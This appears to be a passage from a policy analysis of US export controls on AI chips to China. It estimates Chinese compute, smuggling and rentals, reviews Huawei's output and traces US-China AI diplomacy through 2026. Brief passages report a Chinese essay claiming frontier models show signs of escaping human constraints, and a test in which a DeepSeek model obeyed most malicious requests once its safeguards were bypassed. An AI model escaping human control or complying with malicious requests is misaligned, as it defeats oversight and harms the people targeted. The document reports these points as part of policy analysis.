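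Washington has also loosened the controls by allowing some sales of the H20 and H200. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate that such changes could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. Sales also depend on Beijing, which restricted imports of the H20 soon after Washington allowed its export again.

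Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American.

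### How much computing power China has

The simplest measure is the number of chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips. The Chinese figure was probably too high, because it included 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times ChinaTalk's later estimate for those chips. The projection also counted weak and strong chips equally.

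Most later work instead counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak calculating speed by that of an H100. This measure is fairer but still rough. The H20 scores low on it, although it may serve users faster than an H100. The measure also overstates the performance of Chinese chips, because their less mature software leaves more of their capacity idle.

ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power that Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad, comes to 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

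| Source of chips | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers publish their accounts, and the figure for rentals is the least reliable. A colleague instead estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs to train its models and serve its users, and also arrived at 2.8 million. That analysis, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, says that it relies on a good deal of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

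A third method uses customs records to track the chips. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so these records show where most of them go. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used this method in *Geopolitics of AI*. It found that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including what China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026), adds that China has about 18 percent of the chips, almost twice its share of the computing power. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

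ChinaTalk compares its total with a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, which puts China's share at 14 percent. Excluding the chips that China rents in other countries lowers the share to 9 percent, close to the customs estimate. China probably has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power on its own territory, and rentals add about half as much again.

### Whether one laboratory could have enough

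*Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national chip totals are the wrong measure, because China could match the best American laboratory by giving one of its own enough chips, even if it had fewer overall than the United States. When CSIS made this argument, the largest American training cluster had roughly 100,000 chips, and China could clearly have assembled as many. CSIS expected concentrating chips this way to fail eventually, because a single leading model might need millions of them by 2030.

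That limit is arriving early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. To match the 2025 figure, Beijing would have to give one company 60 percent of the computing power in ChinaTalk's table, which is equivalent to nearly every AI chip in China. OpenAI uses about half its computing power to serve customers, so a laboratory that did only research could match OpenAI's research effort with 30 percent of the table's total. A determined government could arrange that, but it would leave less computing power for the country's other AI companies.

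There is little sign of it so far. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI examined in November 2026, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. CSIS warns that China may hide its large clusters, for instance at aluminium smelters that already use a lot of electricity. It also mentions reports that Chinese developers are training models across several sites at once, which would make the size of any one building a poor guide to the computing power they are using.

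### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed study of smuggling. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reaches this figure by combining two estimates of the same flow.

One estimate starts from allegations about chips that left the legal supply chain, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Courts have yet to test most of these claims, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI scales the total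 up to about 530,000 by assuming that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, although the true share could be anywhere between 10 and 80 percent.

The other estimate starts from the sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Journalists have found between 70 and 100 dealers. Multiplying that number by what each might sell in a year, and adding an allowance for buyers who deal with smugglers directly, gives about 700,000 chips.

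Earlier studies gave broadly similar estimates of chip smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Because each study borrowed from the one before, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 chips when the Supermicro case became public.

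Trade figures provide better corroboration. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Ordinary errors in customs data could explain part of the difference. The newest claim, which is larger, is that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). At the ratio of power to performance that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's chips, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is within the earlier range.

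The ends of that range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, a large unknown for anyone who has to verify a later agreement to limit AI.

Estimates of how much compute China rents overseas are even less precise. ChinaTalk counted known projects, including a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the chips that American cloud companies own and narrows the figure only to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The companies don't publish the figure and apparently don't tell the government either. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) concludes that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, while ChinaTalk's table puts them at slightly more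 than half.

ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use distant data centres for large training runs. Yet KIberblick cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, a leading model from the Beijing laboratory Moonshot. If that report is right, the November rule could have a large effect. Supplying a million H100-equivalents in amounts too small to need a licence would take more than 1,300 unconnected data centres. But the rule applies only to an exporter who knows what the data centre will be used for, so its effect depends heavily on how closely officials investigate.

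### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes most of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to sell 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's expected output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The high end of the estimate is 6 percent.

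Memory is the main bottleneck. Half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. About a third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI assumes the stockpile runs out in 2026 and thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes that year would raise the share only to 11 percent.

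By then, the weakness of the processors themselves will matter more. American and allied controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one Nvidia uses, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines before 2030. Huawei compensates by wiring more chips together, which takes more electricity and hardware. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72.

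Huawei is growing fast, though the comparison with Nvidia can hide this. Its expected output for 2026 exceeds the roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to its two main chips over the previous two years. Sales of its AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. This was partly because official Nvidia exports had paused.

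### The gap between models

China's models are much closer to America's than its chip supply would suggest. On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, Chinese models since 2023 have taken about seven months on average to match the best American ones, with a range of four to 14 months. Gan assumes a similar lag, with the follower starting six months behind.

Other comparisons suggest that China has nearly caught up. *US vs China*, an online dashboard, cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which puts the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one. In 2023 the gap was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. But a gap in scores can shrink even when the lag in time does not, because once the best models approach full marks on a test, a laboratory a year behind will score almost as well as the leader. The lag in months, which has not closed, is a better guide to how long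 a leader could pause.

The gap in quality between American and Chinese models has not widened much, even though the gap in computing power has. This may be because training a near-copy of an existing model takes far less compute than building the original. The chip shortage could also affect what Chinese companies do with their models more than how good the models are. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to *Geopolitics of AI*. Lower prices and smaller markets could explain much of that difference, but a company short of chips also has trouble serving more customers.

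### What Chinese laboratories say

DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Later accounts come mostly from unnamed insiders. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). KIberblick calculates that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027.

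The effect of a doubled release interval on Moonshot's lag would depend on how much each new model improved. If each model still arrived as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot's newest model would on average be six months old instead of three, and its average lag would grow by three months. If each model brought only the same improvement as before, Moonshot would advance at half its former speed and fall another six months behind every year. The report does not say which outcome Moonshot's staff expect. The doubling is also a forecast, made when the rule had been in force for only a week, and it assumes a complete cutoff.

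Z.ai, another Beijing laboratory, had planned to release a model called GLM-5.5 in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. The new chip rule could delay the release until 2027. Z.ai released a smaller model instead and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot, shut out by OpenAI and Anthropic, has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta.

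SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that training on Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek's existing models still ran mostly on Western hardware.

All these people have reasons to slant their accounts. A laboratory may blame Washington for a missed deadline, or say the controls don't work because it wants them loosened. Still, the complaints are specific, and they match the finding that overseas rental is China's largest single source of compute.

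### What the controls cost companies

The best statistical evidence on American companies comes from a 2024 study by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors. It examined suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers and to some that the controls did not cover. They lost about $130 billion in combined market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell. The study found no sign that they made up the loss by finding partners at home or in friendly countries.

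Much of that evidence concerns controls on named Chinese companies in many industries, and it may not apply to AI chips. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of H20s before Washington restricted sales of the chip in April 2025, so Nvidia lost a large market. But factories could not make enough AI chips to meet demand, and Nvidia can usually find another buyer for a chip it cannot sell in China. The loss would be more serious if demand elsewhere weakened.

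The effect on Chinese innovation is harder to isolate. A standard method would compare companies that came under the controls with similar ones that did not, before and after. But Washington targets the most capable companies, and Beijing then subsidises them. If Huawei files more patents afterwards, it could be responding to the shortage or the subsidy, or it could already have been improving faster than its peers. Patent counts are also a poor measure of innovation where the government rewards companies for filing patents.

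### Slowed, or pushed towards self-reliance

Supporters of the controls point to the chip figures. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei a captive market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese competitors. Nvidia stood to gain from ending them, but the growth in Huawei's sales is consistent with his account.

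IFP, an American think tank that favours strict limits on chip sales, responds that Chinese companies cannot take over the market because controls on chipmaking machines prevent them from producing at scale. It also argues that American sales would do little to hold Huawei back, because Beijing will create demand for domestic chips anyway, for example by restricting foreign ones in critical infrastructure. The argument about demand is persuasive, since China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022 and later turned away chips it could have bought.

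A ban on chips raises demand for Huawei's products, while a ban on machines and memory limits how many Huawei can make. The debate often treats these two policies as one. For now, the most plausible reading of the evidence is that China is moving faster towards self-reliance but has less computing power than it would have had without the controls.

Forecasts differ on how long China's lag in AI chips will last. Futurum thinks China could stop relying on foreign suppliers for AI processors by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Chinese engineers have beaten expectations before. In 2022, SMIC made chips that experts had thought its equipment couldn't produce. Futurum's forecast will have been badly wrong if Huawei's output is still close to 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

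#### Why the past is hard to settle

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how many chips China would have had without them. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted markets had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data centre revenue. If China had kept a fifth of the world's AI computing power, it would now have about 4 million H100-equivalents. It has 1.8 million at home, or 2.8 million including rentals, so the controls may have reduced its computing power by 30 to 55 percent.

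This sum is only an illustration. Without controls, China's share might have grown as its laboratories expanded, or fallen as American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. That spending would have widened the gap even if China had been able to buy any chip. China's own restrictions on the H20 also account for some of its shortage.

Stockpiles delay the effect of the controls. Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s while they could, and Huawei built its 2025 chips around processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. A good Chinese model released in 2024 or 2025 was therefore weak evidence of how the country would manage once those supplies ran out. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei's memory supply, the 2024 controls will have their main effect on Huawei's production from 2027.

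Distillation also makes the effect of the chip controls harder to measure. If most of China's progress comes from American work, as in Gan's model, Chinese models could stay close to the frontier despite a severe chip shortage and would fall back once American companies protected their models better. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.5 appears to fit this pattern, but the safeguards and the chip rule reached Z.ai within months of each other, so the delay cannot show which of the two matters more.

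### What chip counts cannot show about cooperation

Denial was also supposed to affect what Beijing wants, or at least what it will accept, and none of these measurements shows whether it has. A shortage of chips could make a government more willing to agree to limits or more determined to escape them. As in Katō's case during the naval talks of 1921 and 1922, much depends on whether the country that is behind expects to fall further behind without a deal. A Chinese official who believes Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei has reason to bargain now, while one who believes Futurum's has good reason to wait two years and negotiate from strength. Outsiders do not know which forecast Chinese leaders believe.

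China's response to the controls so far gives little indication of how it would answer an offer to lift them in return for restraint, because it has been responding to denial alone. Licences under the November rule depend on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, and the earlier rules depended on how powerful a chip was and who was buying it. None of these rules specified what limits on its own AI development would restore China's access to chips.

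## What Washington and Beijing have exchanged over AI since 2023

Since 2023 the United States and China have exchanged promises about AI, restrictions on each other's imports, and some permission to buy chips. Unlike chip counts, these dealings show what each government was willing to give up. A concession is part of a trade if it depends on a concession from the other side. It is a costly signal, in Kydd's sense, if a government only pretending to be cooperative would not have made it. Exchanges that are neither trades nor costly signals are talk, which can still matter in a crisis.

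### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, a month after Washington tightened the chip controls. Their officials held one session, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said afterwards the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second session.

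The presidents made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to match it. China therefore gave Washington something it wanted without getting a new commitment in return. But China probably gave up little, because it is hard to imagine Communist Party leaders wanting a machine to make that decision. Nobody outside China can check the promise, since it concerns procedures deep inside a nuclear command system. In both respects it resembled Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

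### Minerals against chips

China can also deny inputs to its rivals. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and computer drives. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and began requiring export licences for both in August 2023. When Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024, Beijing banned sales of both metals to the United States the next day.

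In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some Western car factories soon ran short. In late May Washington stopped sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that ban in early July, after Beijing agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

The truce did not last. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they held at least a 50 percent stake. On 9 October China announced controls on more rare earths, and on foreign goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. President Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff.

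Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and cut some tariffs, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. Each side could check the other's compliance by reading published regulations and customs figures. However, the suspended controls were only weeks old, and the American chip controls and China's licensing requirements of April 2025 stayed in force.

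Governments have a reason to impose new restrictions before a summit if they can trade them away there. In DigiChina's Stanford University forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that escalating in order to de-escalate has become a dead end. He says Trump and Xi had pledged in Busan to avoid steps the other side would see as major escalations, especially new controls on chips or rare earths. He had expected their next summit to reaffirm the pledge, but it apparently did not.

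In September 2026 the leaders extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. The White House said it was still working to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). American officials evidently thought that China had not fully delivered, but they renewed the deal anyway. Short renewals limit what either side can lose, as Schelling advised, but they also give companies and governments little time to plan around the deal.

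### Chips that Beijing was slow to buy

Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal over magnets, so the United States was trading chips for minerals. In August Nvidia also agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200, also for a fee. The licensing rule that followed in January 2026 capped shipments and required buyers to keep the chips away from military users, but it did not limit the models that buyers could train.

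The sales were also poor evidence of goodwill, because Lutnick had said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials appear to have taken the risk of dependence seriously. That same month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and the authorities later discouraged companies from buying the chip.

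The H200 met similar resistance. In May 2026, contributors to the DigiChina forum reported that Beijing was still holding up sales that Washington had approved. One contributor, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, says China's leading AI companies want the computing power, while security officials accept American chips only as a stopgap. Six months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

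Bessent's explanation was that China was trying to build its own chips. Another possible reason is that Chinese companies could rent newer Nvidia chips abroad and so needed the H200 less. The American rule of November 2026 restricts these rentals. If orders for the H200 then rise, rented chips were probably part of the reason.

Beijing also had reason to doubt that the supply would last, because Washington had already restricted three earlier chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. A company that builds its data centres around the H200 could lose its supply in the same way. This commitment problem makes chips a weaker incentive for restraint than China's shortage would imply. Chinese companies may want the chips badly, but the Chinese government, which would have to sign any agreement, seems much less eager for them.

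### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that the two leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. They also agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts. Both described "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but the White House meant manageable competition and a list of deals. For Foreign Minister Wang Yi, stability also required the United States to keep competition within "proper limits" and respect China's core interests. The White House listed rare earths among its concerns, but China's main statement did not mention them. Liu thinks the Board of Trade will not address AI and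 advanced chips.

A new American model, Anthropic's Mythos, may have done more than diplomacy to put AI on the agenda. According to Lee, Chinese officials were sceptical at first when Anthropic gave only selected users access to the model, which has strong hacking abilities. They suspected hype, or an excuse to shut China out. Later they began to worry that American companies would have such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this worry gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

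If she is right, withholding a model helped to bring China into talks by making it feel vulnerable. That vulnerability made only a narrow set of topics attractive. Lee adds that Beijing also sees AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, as a chance to leap ahead. A government with both views has reason to want a crisis channel but not to slow its own laboratories.

Washington had also been applying pressure before the summit, which still went ahead. According to Fudan University, the White House issued a memorandum accusing mainly Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to align allies' controls on technology.

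### The September agreement

Bessent raised AI at trade talks the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After the visit, each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

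| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over systems that surpass humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list does not use it. Wang Yi added that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)), but neither government's sentences on AI include this promise. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,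 warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The agreement does not limit what either country may build. Its most practical part is the incident channel, which some observers have compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. A useful warning would also reveal something about the model or laboratory involved, which is also a problem with inspections. The channel also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

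Former American officials have defended the talks, arguing that they give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese delegates a good reason to say little.

### Did the November talks take place?

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Bessent said at a gala in New York on 10 November that the United States had begun a new round of dialogue with China and that the two governments were building a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026)). The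 talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the November talks as due. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session or any results from one. Officials may have met in private, or Bessent may have been counting the September session or preparatory contacts as the start of the round. A missed date would matter mainly because the date was one of the few specific promises in the September agreement.

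### Shenzhen and human control of military AI

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's new limits on overseas data centres, announced that Monday, took effect on the day of the meeting. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked whether the agreement would affect the summit, Mao Ning criticised closed and exclusive "small circles" and said that the two sides were in contact about the meeting (曾 2026, in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Xi still greeted Trump at the airport, a rare honour.

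Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and he called this one of the trip's major achievements. He said at one point that humans had to be involved in "any military decisions", but at another only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording could rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the second would allow thousands of such drones once a general had ordered the attack.

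The Chinese account is different again. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control. It does not mention military AI or any agreement by Trump on AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentions them. In Lima, both governments had published the same commitment on nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more weapons but is less certain, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work.

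Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the wider meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He said the military understanding was unrelated to that competition.

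### What chips bought and what controls blocked

| Step | What the United States gave | What China gave | Kind of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A meeting | A meeting | Talk |
| Lima, November 2024 | A promise it had already made | The same promise, new for China | Talk |
| H20 sales, July 2025 | Access to a weaker chip | Rare-earth magnets | Trade |
| Busan, October 2025 | Suspension of the ownership rule, lower tariffs | Suspension of the October mineral controls | Trade |
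| H200 sales, from December 2025 | Access to a stronger chip | Few orders | An offer that China largely declined |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold talks on AI | The same | Talk |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same | Talk, useful if the channel works |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control of major military operations, by its own account | The same, by the American account only | Talk |

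None of these steps was a clear costly signal. The H200 decision comes closest, but Washington also wanted revenue and Chinese dependence on American technology.

Selling chips to China did not lead to any visible restraint in AI development. This is weak evidence that it never could, because Washington does not seem to have asked for any. It asked for magnets and money, and got the magnets to some extent. Rare earths suit this kind of trade because the buyer can count what arrives. Limits on training runs would be much harder to check, and the Chinese government might want something other than chips in return for them, since it hesitates to accept the H200 at all.

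The two governments kept meeting while Washington withheld chips. Biden and Xi agreed to the Geneva talks weeks after one tightening of the chip controls, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen days after another. Taiwan was a more serious obstacle. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control and blamed American arms sales to the island. But the chip controls may have affected what the AI talks could achieve. The Chinese delegation complained about them in Geneva, and nobody outside the two governments knows what China might have offered if the controls had been negotiable. Officials may also have decided not to propose some meetings because they expected a refusal, and there is no way to count those.

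The summits also covered tariffs, Iran, Taiwan, fentanyl and farm goods. Either government could have traded a concession on AI for one on another issue, so even a clear Chinese promise would be hard to trace to any single American policy.

### What Chinese officials say about AI risk

Chinese officials consistently present China as the side that wants cooperation. Mao Ning calls AI the common wealth of humanity, and according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), Beijing described the dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway" for advancing AI. But Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said in July that the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

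In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on AI risk. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

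The essay would be important if it reflected Xi's own beliefs, because in models of AI races a government that greatly fears losing control has a selfish reason to pause. But other motives could explain it. A country that is behind in AI gains from any limit that slows the country ahead, whether or not it fears the technology. The Party may also want to prepare its officials for stricter rules at home, or to appeal to developing countries that distrust American companies. Qiushi publishes Xi's speeches, but it also carries essays by officials and scholars that are not statements of policy.

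A government can also publish a warning without giving anything up. Delaying a leading model for safety reasons, or letting foreigners inspect a large data centre, would be much better evidence of what Beijing wants. American statements deserve the same caution, since officials in Washington have offered to discuss the risks of AI while promising to stay ahead in it.

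## Strategists' proposals for denial, restraint or both

The United States has traded chips to China for magnets and money, but it does not seem to have offered chips in return for limits on Chinese AI. Some strategists think it should. Others would keep the export controls whatever China does, persuade both countries to stop, or threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Nearly all of them expect advanced AI to be dangerous and think the United States is ahead, but they disagree about how it should use its lead.

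### Protecting the lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the most detailed recent case for denial and describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In the better one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the worse one, Chinese models trail by only a few months and cheap Chinese systems have spread around the world.

Anthropic considers compute the most important ingredient in advanced AI. Chinese laboratories have talent, energy and data but too few chips, and Anthropic believes they have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. It thinks blocking those routes would extend the American lead, and that a longer lead would be safer because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that safety talks with China are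 most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

The chip counts support the claim that Chinese companies are short of computing power. The claim about safety is also plausible. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap makes the leader more careful, as long as the rivals don't also become more hostile. The claim about talks has much less support, because Anthropic offers no case in which a large lead brought a rival to an agreement. The Soviet Union turned down the Baruch Plan in 1946, when the United States had a nuclear monopoly, although Japan did accept a smaller fleet in 1922.

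Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations by 2025. An American government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common way to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is a good reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but it does not show that a wider gap would make Chinese laboratories more careful. A company short of chips might use even fewer of them for safety tests.

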